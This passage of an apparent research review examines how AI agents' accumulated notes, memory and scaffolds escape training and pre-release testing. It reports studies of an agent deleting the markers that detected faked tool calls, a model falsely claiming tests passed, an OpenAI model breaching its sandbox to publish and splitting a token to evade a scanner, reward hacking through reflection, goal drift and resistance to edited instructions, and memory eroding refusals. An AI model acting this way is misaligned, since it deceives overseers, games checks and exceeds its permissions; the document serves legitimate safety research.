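In a separate experiment, the DGM had to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent earned points for avoiding imitation and then for making real calls, up to 2. Over 150 steps, the DGM produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the logging and then tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the output.

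Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the check could no longer detect invented tool results and the model could go on inventing them. Jenny Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means optimizing the measure instead of solving the problem it stands for.

This was visible in the code but not in the score. The recorded difference between agent 114 and its parent shows that the lines with the markers were deleted and replaced with a new log format. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer might take for routine tidying. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. Objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were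 not hidden.

Selecting agents by score kept whatever raised the score, including damage to the scorer, as with the invented coding agent's note about editing tests. Because the DGM favours high-scoring parents, an agent that cheated undetected would also have been likely to become a parent of further agents.

### A playbook that grows

Other systems leave the scaffold's code unchanged and accumulate written advice. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticizes earlier methods, including Reflexion, for building context for single interactions, which kept long-term knowledge from accumulating. Asking a model to keep rewriting one growing document doesn't work reliably either. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes)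 and whose accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

Their method, ACE, avoids such collapses by never rewriting the whole playbook. The playbook is a list of short entries, each containing a strategy, a fact or a common mistake, along with counts of how often it has helped or harmed. One model call attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. A second examines the attempt and draws lessons from it, and a third turns the lessons into new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.1 is used for all three calls, so none of the lessons come from a stronger model.

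On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications such as email by writing code, the average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% when the agent updated its playbook after each test task, and to 59.5% when it also began with a playbook prepared on separate training tasks. The agent had no correct answers to learn from, but it could see whether its code ran. The higher score was close to the 60.3% of the system then at the top of the public leaderboard, which used GPT-4.1. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues caution that the two systems differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

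Qizheng Zhang and colleagues' results on financial documents show what happens without such feedback. One task, Formula, involves calculations, and the other, FiNER, involves labeling each item with one of 139 categories. Without correct answers, updating the playbook during the test raised the Formula score from 67.5% to 78.5% but lowered the FiNER score from 70.7% to 67.3%. With correct answers, FiNER rose to 76.7%. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory system, did worse than no memory on both tasks without correct answers. The researchers conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook. On FiNER, the agent apparently could not tell good lessons from bad ones, so it accumulated both.

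ACE can therefore remove errors, but only those it detects. In tests with deliberately bad lessons, it stayed above the model's normal performance unless every update was harmful. The counters probably help, since an entry that keeps leading to failed code builds up a bad record. They help less when nothing in the environment reveals the failure.

Most of the improvement comes early. When ACE prepared its playbook on the AppWorld training tasks alone, with correct answers, one pass raised the average by 14.4 points. Repeating the same tasks, for up to five passes in all, brought the total gain to 17.0 points. Repetition would be expected to add less than the first pass, and new tasks might have added more. But these results don't show gains continuing over a long series of new tasks, which open-ended accumulation would require.

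The method also works with several other models, and in medicine and database queries. This shows that a model can write a useful playbook in many fields. It doesn't show that a playbook from one field helps in another, and an entry about the quirks of an email program won't help with a diagnosis.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor to ACE, treats ACE's routine of attempting, reflecting and editing as one possible skill among many, and lets the skill evolve along with the notes. It reports higher accuracy in training than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. Notes written by a strong model still lose some value when a weaker model uses them, though the loss is 4 to 7% smaller than with earlier methods. In the notation, this system improves U as well as e, but its lessons also come from runs on training tasks.

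### How far Byrnes's claim still holds

In early 2025, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* said that publicly available models lacked selection that accumulates outside the context window and training. That is no longer true of the best research systems. The DGM's archive and ACE's playbook persist beyond any single context window, and both systems select what to build on without changing the weights. Voyager's skill library arguably did a modest version of this two years earlier.

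However, Byrnes was asking about open-ended accumulation of the kind that produced modern mathematics. The DGM's evidence comes from runs of 80 steps and ACE's from single benchmarks. Both systems improved substantially, and part of the improvement built on earlier improvements, but neither result shows whether the process would continue for a thousand times as long. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors that address particular weaknesses. The Huxley-Gödel Machine includes descendants' performance in its measure of an agent, so it can favour an agent whose descendants do well over one that only scores well itself. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without a separate period of evolution.

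These systems can still qualify while relying on an outside scorer, because Byrnes allows that an AI could acquire all three ingredients through external tests alone, as evolution did. He says the mixture of tests and judgment is not important to his larger point. But the reliance does affect where these systems can improve, because only some fields have reliable tests. The strongest results here come from code, which can be tested by running it. Byrnes also quotes Pope's condition for autonomous learning, that a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 seems not to have met this condition on FiNER when correct answers weren't provided.

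The situation is most likely to have changed outside programming. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for self-modification editable too, and improves across domains as a result. If similar gains also appear in fields without a reliable scorer, little of Byrnes's claim will hold. On the evidence above, the claim is out of date for software and similar tasks, where an agent can accumulate working procedures around fixed weights for at least some weeks. It still holds for fields where the agent must rely on its own judgment, because that judgment comes from the weights, which don't improve as the agent accumulates notes.

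## Whether training and testing reach the external layer

The lost-correction argument's assumption that capability in the external layer arrives without a training pass is only partly true. Training set the weights of the model that writes and reads the notes, and some developers now train models inside scaffolds that keep notes or summaries. Training can shape how a model handles stored text, even if it never changes the text directly. How much training can do, and how much developers can test, depends on how the later external layer develops.

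| How the external layer arises | What training could instil | What developers could test before release |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold resembles the one in reinforcement learning | Habits of writing and using notes, over runs as long as those in training | (w, e₀), and (w, eₜ) up to that length |
| The agent accumulates contents that training never included | General habits with notes and tools, and firm norms | (w, e₀), and samples of what eₜ might contain |
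| Outsiders build a new scaffold after release | Only what carries over from other scaffolds | (w, e₀), but not the outsiders' starting layer e₀′ |
| Developers train transcripts or skills into new weights w′ | Corrections to what the agent learned in use | (w′, e₀) |

### Reinforcement learning inside the scaffold

In the usual form of compaction, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor trains its Composer model with this step inside the reinforcement learning loop. The reward at the end of a task then depends on the summaries along the way. If a summary omits the test server's port number, the rest of the run goes badly, the reward is low, and gradient descent makes such omissions rarer. Another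 system, MemAgent, learns through reinforcement learning to maintain a fixed-length memory while reading long inputs.

But training of this kind reinforces only what the reward measures. If the coding agent had trained in this way, the set-up would determine whether training discouraged its note about editing tests. If the scaffold emptied the notes file after every training task, the note could not affect later tasks, so training would give no signal about it. If the file persisted and the reward counted passing tests, training would favour the note, because later attempts would pass more often. To teach the agent to leave the note out, developers would need both a persistent file and a reward that penalizes edited tests.

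Training also covers only as many steps as its longest runs. If those runs last T steps, gradient descent has trained the model only with e₀ through e_T. An agent trained on day-long tasks that then keeps its notes for a month spends 29 of the 30 days beyond that range.

Training may help considerably within the range. Salle and colleagues ran several models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, and varied how soon it compacted the conversation into a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 with late compaction but only 0.38 with early compaction on PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate research papers. The newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more practice in continuing from them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

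### Contents that training never included

An agent operating beyond the range of its training has to rely on habits that carry over. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) roughly measures how well they do. In each trial, an agent received a rule and did a long stretch of ordinary work. The scaffold then compacted the conversation, and someone asked for an action the rule forbade. Five of the nine rules were organizational, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The other four matched safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not destroying a production database. Across seven models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organizational rules and by 6 for the safety norms.

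The norms in w mostly held even once the text was gone, which supports the view that a well-trained model carries some of its alignment with it. The comparison favours those norms by design, because Chen chose requests that models tend to refuse without a written rule. It doesn't show how many of a company's own rules developers could train in as firmly.

Developers can also test for problems by writing sample notes and loading them into the agent. For coding agents, *OctoBench* (2026) places project documents and memory files in the test environment, then checks whether the agent treats them as authoritative, resumes the recorded work without contradiction and updates the files accurately. But people wrote these files for the test, and an agent's own file may contain lessons nobody thought to include. A thousand possible lessons also form 499,500 pairs, so developers can't test every pair,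 let alone every possible file.

### Scaffolds that outsiders build

Developers can't train or test a model in a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. If outsiders start from e₀′, the developers' results for (w, e₀) apply only to the extent that e₀ and e₀′ have similar effects.

Chen's study includes a case where training and testing don't reach the external layer. After compaction, GLM-5.1 broke organizational rules in 7% of trials when it had written the summary itself, but in 53% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written it. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance. The same weights looked safe or unsafe depending on which model wrote the summary, and someone building a scaffold might choose that model for its price.

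Salle and colleagues found that using a small, cheap model as the summarizer can also reduce capability. With summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to test (w, e₀′) themselves and correct any problems through instructions and code.

### Training the gains back into the weights

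Developers can also collect what agents learned in use, such as transcripts of successful tasks, and train a new model w′ on it, as Christiano planned to do with written reasoning. They can drop transcripts in which the agent edited a test, or penalize the edit directly. Testing also becomes easier, because a habit that used to appear only when the agent had a month of notes may now appear in (w′, e₀), where the notes file is empty.

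Bad lessons can enter the weights along with good ones. For example, a company might collect 10,000 transcripts of successful tasks, in 200 of which the agent edited a test. A filter that catches nine out of ten of these would leave 20 marked as successes, so the new model may still learn to edit tests. Tests of (w′, e₀) would also miss the effect of any notes that w′ inherits from the old model.

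OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, after failures in long runs, the company found that its models had become worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. OpenAI trained the model to remember them better and says it then stayed aligned for longer, but gives no figures for the improvement. The training targeted a general skill rather than the contents of an agent's notes, but it shows developers using a weight update to correct a weakness that appeared only after long use.

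### What tests before release include

A test can reveal the effects of accumulated notes only if the agent has some. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, finds five agents with no memory that lasts from one task to the next, four of which exist only for benchmarks. The five agents that do have persistent memory, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are tools for interactive work. Starting afresh makes sense for a benchmark, where each task should count separately, but it means such tests measure (w, e₀) however many tasks they contain.

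Outside evaluators also have little time. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators received early versions as well as the final candidates, and at least one had a version without the usual safety training. They could test the model heavily in that time by running many tasks at once, but they couldn't see what customers' agents would write over the following months.

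Developers vary the external layer when they test for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records, for example, flexible limits on the amount of text in cyber evaluations and repeated attempts in tests on chemical and biological weapons. These tests measure how much more a model can do with such help, while an alignment test would have to measure whether the model still behaves as intended when it has that help.

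Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), states a similar limit. It concentrates on capabilities that models acquire through gradient descent and leaves goal drift to future work. But it also includes monitoring and access controls for models in use, which could help regardless of where a capability came from.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

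In July 2026, OpenAI described its limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During this internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it off outside networks, and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later records cite it.

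In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that graded them. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

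Earlier models usually gave up when they met such barriers, so tests for shorter runs were unlikely to find this behaviour. OpenAI's controls also tended to check actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, gave the model further training and added a monitor that follows whole runs. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

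The account is stronger evidence about testing than about notes. It shows that tests of short runs failed to predict behaviour in long ones, but not how much of the difference came from growth in e. A long run increases e by giving a model more attempts and more results to build on, but OpenAI had also trained a more persistent model, so w was different too. Claim 3 did not hold in this case, because staff noticed the problem and stopped the model, although they could not take back the published method.

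### Written rules as a substitute for training

People can write instructions when they can't run a training pass. Developers publish specifications of how a model should behave, operators put rules in the system prompt, which the model receives before a conversation, and users add rules to an agent's memory. The coding agent's owners could write "never edit a test to make it pass" and see the effect on the next task.

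Updating the weights takes longer than writing a rule, but afterwards the change is present whatever text the model receives. A written rule works only while it is in the model's context, and only as well as earlier training taught the model to follow such rules. Writing a rule also doesn't measure the model's errors, so whoever writes it has to test it to know whether it works.

Models follow rules well while they can read them. In Chen's study, no model broke a rule in 189 trials with the rule in full view, but models given no rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. After one compaction, they took it 30% of the time. Three independent AI judges reviewed 81 of the compacted trials. By majority vote, they found that the rule had survived in 18 summaries, and no agent broke it in those trials. The rule was missing from the other 63 summaries, and agents broke it in 40% of those trials.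 Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably makes the problem look worse than usual. In a separate comparison, agents broke the rule in 7% of trials with summaries of up to 300 words and in 28% with summaries of 15 words.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent that was told to suggest deletions but not make them without the user's approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and the rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the rule's absence was not the only cause. The agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, and stronger models may do better.

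Stronger models also lose rules. Salle and colleagues studied long tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online or deriving their version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the scaffold included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

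Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This difference resembles Soares's argument on a small scale. If a summary omits how the program works, the agent will run into an error and read the files again, but it will meet no such error if the summary omits a rule against going online. Task scores can therefore stay high even when summaries drop such rules.

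Unlike the transition that Soares fears, this loss is gradual and fairly easy to reduce. In a test on three models, Chen found that violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved through compaction. They rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in memory. Wang and colleagues stored constraints separately and added them back after each summary. This preserved over 90% of them, and the model then complied in 93 to 96% of tests.

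Even with the text in view, a model may not follow it when another text conflicts with it. OpenAI's model, for example, did not follow the instruction to post only to Slack. *Inside the Scaffold* finds that Cline and Gemini CLI let the model add to the persistent instructions that later sessions read. In such agents, the instructions that substitute for training are part of the changing layer they are supposed to constrain.

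### Whether a better scaffold requires a new evaluation

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models, not the systems people build with them, but signatories agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available at run time, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

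A signatory must assess the risks in full before release, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier case for accepting them. Such grounds include material changes through additional tools, more computation at run time or new ways of building the model into other systems. If the developer deliberately changes the model, the assessment must come before the new version goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

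A developer would therefore probably have to reassess its model before adding long-term memory to its own product, if the change was material. If an outsider builds the scaffold, the developer has to reassess only once it has grounds to think that its safety case no longer holds, and it then has a "reasonable amount of time" to respond. The slow growth of one company's notes file is unlikely to trigger a reassessment, because the weights, tools and scaffold all stay the same and the model's developer may never see the file.

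The Code creates other occasions for testing. Each signatory chooses trigger points for lighter evaluations, which may be based on elapsed time or changes in a model's tools, and must describe them in its safety framework, whether published or confidential. Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that haven't changed. As the Future of Life Institute notes, evaluations must match the model's expected use, for example in their scaffolding and tools. If most customers run a model with months of stored notes, a developer would find it hard to argue that tests with no stored notes meet that requirement.

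## Whether behaviour stays aligned when only the external layer changes

The most direct test of the disagreement is to keep a model's weights fixed, change its notes and tools, and measure whether it still behaves as its developers and users intend. If Christiano's hope that an aligned model will try to think in an aligned way is correct, a well-trained model will go on behaving well. If the new-misalignment claim is correct, some material in the external layer will make the model behave worse. Let F(w, e) be the share of test cases in which a system with weights w and external layer e misbehaves. With the same test cases and weights, any reliable difference between F(w, eₜ) and F(w, e₀) comes from the external layer.

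### What the experiment has to control for

To test whether a growing memory makes an agent commit more violations, an experiment needs to compare the agent with the same model working on the same tasks without memory. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations increased as its memory grew, but an agent without memory also committed more violations over time. Enron was heading for collapse during this period, and the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

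It also has to separate what the notes contain from the mere presence of more text, since models can do worse on long inputs whatever the inputs are about. If nₜ is neutral material as long as eₜ, then

F(w, eₜ) − F(w, e₀) = [F(w, eₜ) − F(w, nₜ)] + [F(w, nₜ) − F(w, e₀)]

Few experiments measure both the effect of the contents (eₜ − nₜ) and the effect of having more to read (nₜ − e₀).

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds no clear correlation between these meltdowns and the context window filling up.

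### Created, revealed and amplified misalignment

Suppose the coding agent with the bad note keeps editing tests. The external layer may have created the problem, if the note gave the agent an aim, such as making test reports look good, that it now carries into unrelated work. Or the layer may have revealed a disposition, already in the weights, to edit tests whenever honest fixes keep failing. The agent's growing skill would then have only brought it harder tasks, on which those fixes do fail. The layer may also have amplified an old error, if the agent edited tests now and then from the start and a saved script now lets it do so quickly in every project.

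Strictly speaking, changing the external layer can only reveal dispositions that a fixed network already has, because its weights determine its response to every possible input. But created aims, revealed dispositions and amplified errors still need different remedies. If a note created the aim, deleting the note removes it. A revealed disposition will come back until someone retrains the model. An error amplified by a script shrinks if the owners take away the script.

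Experimenters can test whether an agent's notes gave it a new aim or amplified one it already had. They can put an agent with empty notes into the same situation, and if it misbehaves there too, the notes did not create the problem. Giving the same notes to a different model shows how much of the behaviour depends on the weights. If the agent tried and failed to cause the same harm before the notes existed, that suggests amplification. A new aim should also show up in tasks unrelated to the notes.

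### Reward hacking through reflection

Early work on this question studied feedback within a single context window. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Pan and co-authors from the same year suggesting that feedback a model receives while in use can lead it into reward hacking. In the paper's experiment, a model attempted a task, saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again, with all of this still in its context. In one task, the only way to earn a high reward was to edit a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished.

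GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Zero cases in 10,000 puts the rate for a single attempt below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At 0.03%, it would take about 67 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour once, and the comparable runs in the paper gave GPT-4o mini only ten. Repetition alone therefore cannot explain the increase. In GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above 0% to as much as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds.

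The experimenters had shown the model its reward and asked it to get more, so the reflections did not need to create a wish for reward. More plausibly, they revealed a willingness to falsify a record when nothing else would score. In the most serious task, where a model had to tamper with its own reward function, none of the tested models succeeded through reflection alone. The result still shows that testing before release can miss such behaviour, since someone who had tried GPT-4o mini 10,000 times with an empty context would have concluded that it did not falsify checklists.

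### Goal drift

An agent can also gradually stop following its instructions. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and measures it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, while news stories and stakeholder emails push it toward profit. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in stocks matching its goal. If that share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

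All four models drifted when the prompt stated the goal plainly. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure was environmental. A more forceful prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift considerably.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held.

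To find the cause of the drift, Arike and his co-authors replaced the profit-seeking period with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own replies with strings of nonsense, the models became more likely to go wrong as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant, and Arike and his co-authors call it suggestive.

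They also swapped histories between models, which separates w from e better than anything else in the study. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude's history, and Claude began to buy the wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. A large gap between the two models remained in both cases. Both the history and the weights mattered, although most of the individual differences were again not significant.

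*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. Under the original pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps. This result favours the view that better training carries over. But when the same models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only the two GPT-5 models stuck to the goal consistently. Reasoning before acting helped in this test, but more for some model families than others.

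One of these experiments comes close to testing whether an agent accepts correction. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Claude that reasons first usually switched. The experimenters did not announce the change, so the models that kept seeking profit may not have detected it, and the result doesn't show that they valued profit. Even so, an owner who tried to correct such an agent by editing its instructions would fail because of the agent's own history.

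Drift measures obedience, which is not always the same as good conduct. In a second environment, an emergency room, agents were told to treat insured patients first, and they "drifted" if they put the sickest patients first instead. Most models recovered well there, even from a history of drift. Menon and colleagues think this is most likely because the task was simpler, but they do not rule out the models' own leanings.

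*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports evidence for such leanings in a more realistic setting, where agents write software under a system-prompt constraint. The agents drifted much more in one direction than in the other, and the paper names the model's own values as a likely factor, along with adversarial pressure and accumulated context. If the same amount of context moves an agent easily toward some goals and hardly at all toward others, the preference was probably in the weights, and the context allowed it to affect behaviour.

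### Misevolution

The experiments so far put pressure on a model or gave it another agent's record. An agent that gets worse through its own ordinary work would be more troubling for Christiano's hope. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution. The paper also found that models that retrain themselves became less safe as training went on, but retraining changes w, which is a different question. Its experiments on memory, tools and workflows do not change the weights.

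The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which distilled strategies from its own attempts at ordinary software problems over three rounds. With no memory, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A short instruction to treat its memories as reference only, and to decide for itself, raised refusals to 66.9%. This partial recovery without any training suggests that the strategies had suppressed the agent's caution without removing it. However, the comparison did not control for context length, so part of the fall in refusals could come from the longer context.

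In another experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models short records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the rating each action received. In more than 60% of 40 new cases, models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best history over the one that served the user. In one case, a medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe. Shao and his co-authors wrote the records to make a shortcut attractive, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But this result comes closer than the fall in refusals to showing an aim created by the records, because the agent worked for high ratings, which only the records mentioned.

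An agent's behaviour can change abruptly under fixed weights when a single entry in memory triggers the change. In a simulated service job of 100 rounds, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B behaved stably until, somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed at the next check. This falls far short of a sharp left turn, because each check used only ten queries and the failure concerned a refund policy.

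The tool results look more like ordinary errors that persist because the agent saves them. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that they might write a tool for, such as unpacking an archive, followed by a similar task where a careless tool would be dangerous. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. Language models write insecure code anyway, so without a comparison against agents that write fresh code each time, the figure cannot show that saving the tool made matters worse. Agents also rarely spotted malicious code in projects they took from the internet. The best model refused 7.28% of these projects, but 69.0% once its prompt asked it to assess safety first, which suggests it could recognize much of the danger but had not been checking for it.

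In the workflow experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the arrangement of calls to Qwen2.5-72B that best solved programming problems. The winning workflow generated three solutions and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request meant the one that worked. This is a fairly pure case of amplification, since the model already complied with most such requests and the new workflow made its compliance more effective.

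### Stored experience with a length control

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, added the missing control. Their agents built up memories only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. In a separate condition, the researchers removed the memories and padded the system instructions to keep the input the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

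| Model | Web: no memory | Web: with memory | Web: padding only | Household: no memory | Household: with memory | Household: padding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

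On the web tasks, the memories added between 5 and 15 points over padding of the same length, while padding alone added at most 3. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance by themselves, but the overall pattern is not, because all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks in a companion experiment with memories prepared in advance. Retrieving more memories at once also did more harm, although each memory was harmless by itself. In the household experiment, the rates rose early, levelled off and never returned to where they started, and behaviour declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

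To find out why, Zhao and colleagues inspected cases where a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory supplied either a generic procedure for completing a task or a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. The memories contained many examples of acting but none of declining to act. In the remaining cases, the memory mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so the agent completed a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. On the household tasks, these formatting cases made up 26.5% of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9% of Claude's. They are amplification, so counting them as a loss of alignment overstates the effect.

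The other cases are harder to classify. All these models already carried out many harmful requests without memories, so the tendency to comply was in the weights. Adding memories led the agents to carry out more of these requests but did not give them new goals. When the researchers included memories of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. The agents seem to have picked up a general tendency to act or refuse from their memories, without learning much about when each is right.

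Padding rules out length as the cause, but having any memory at all might still make an agent careless. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares no memory, neutral memory and memory that could bias the agent's use of a tool. In every model, and however the memories were delivered, biased memories did a lot of damage while neutral ones did little. The effect persisted when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased. Each biased memory stated the personal context it came from, which was enough information to determine whether it applied.

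### Whether more memory means more trouble

To test whether the effect grows as memory accumulates, Al-Tawaha and colleagues took a snapshot of an office assistant's memory every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 test requests on each snapshot. They counted a violation only if the agent handled the request safely without memory and the harmful content could be traced to the memory. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's file.

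With designs that search an entire long memory, violations rose as the memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% of test requests in two synthetic offices. With a design that favours recent entries, the rate stayed flat, mostly between 10% and 20%. These are stress-test figures, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Most of the rise remained when the order of the interactions was shuffled, and it depended mainly on how much unsuitable material the memory held. These are failures of relevance and discretion, and the assistant did not become more goal-directed as its memory grew.

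The same study tested newer models as developers' assistants on two platforms where the agent keeps its notes in plain files. The researchers left one of the agent's own workflow notes in place, surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes, and checked whether the agent exposed passwords. Exposure rose with the amount of surrounding text in all seven combinations of model and platform. It rose least for Claude Opus 4.6 and most for Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 ended at two of 20 tests (10%) on one platform and six of 20 (30%) on the other. No agent flagged anything as unsafe. Because length and content grew together, the result may partly be the ordinary effect of a long context.

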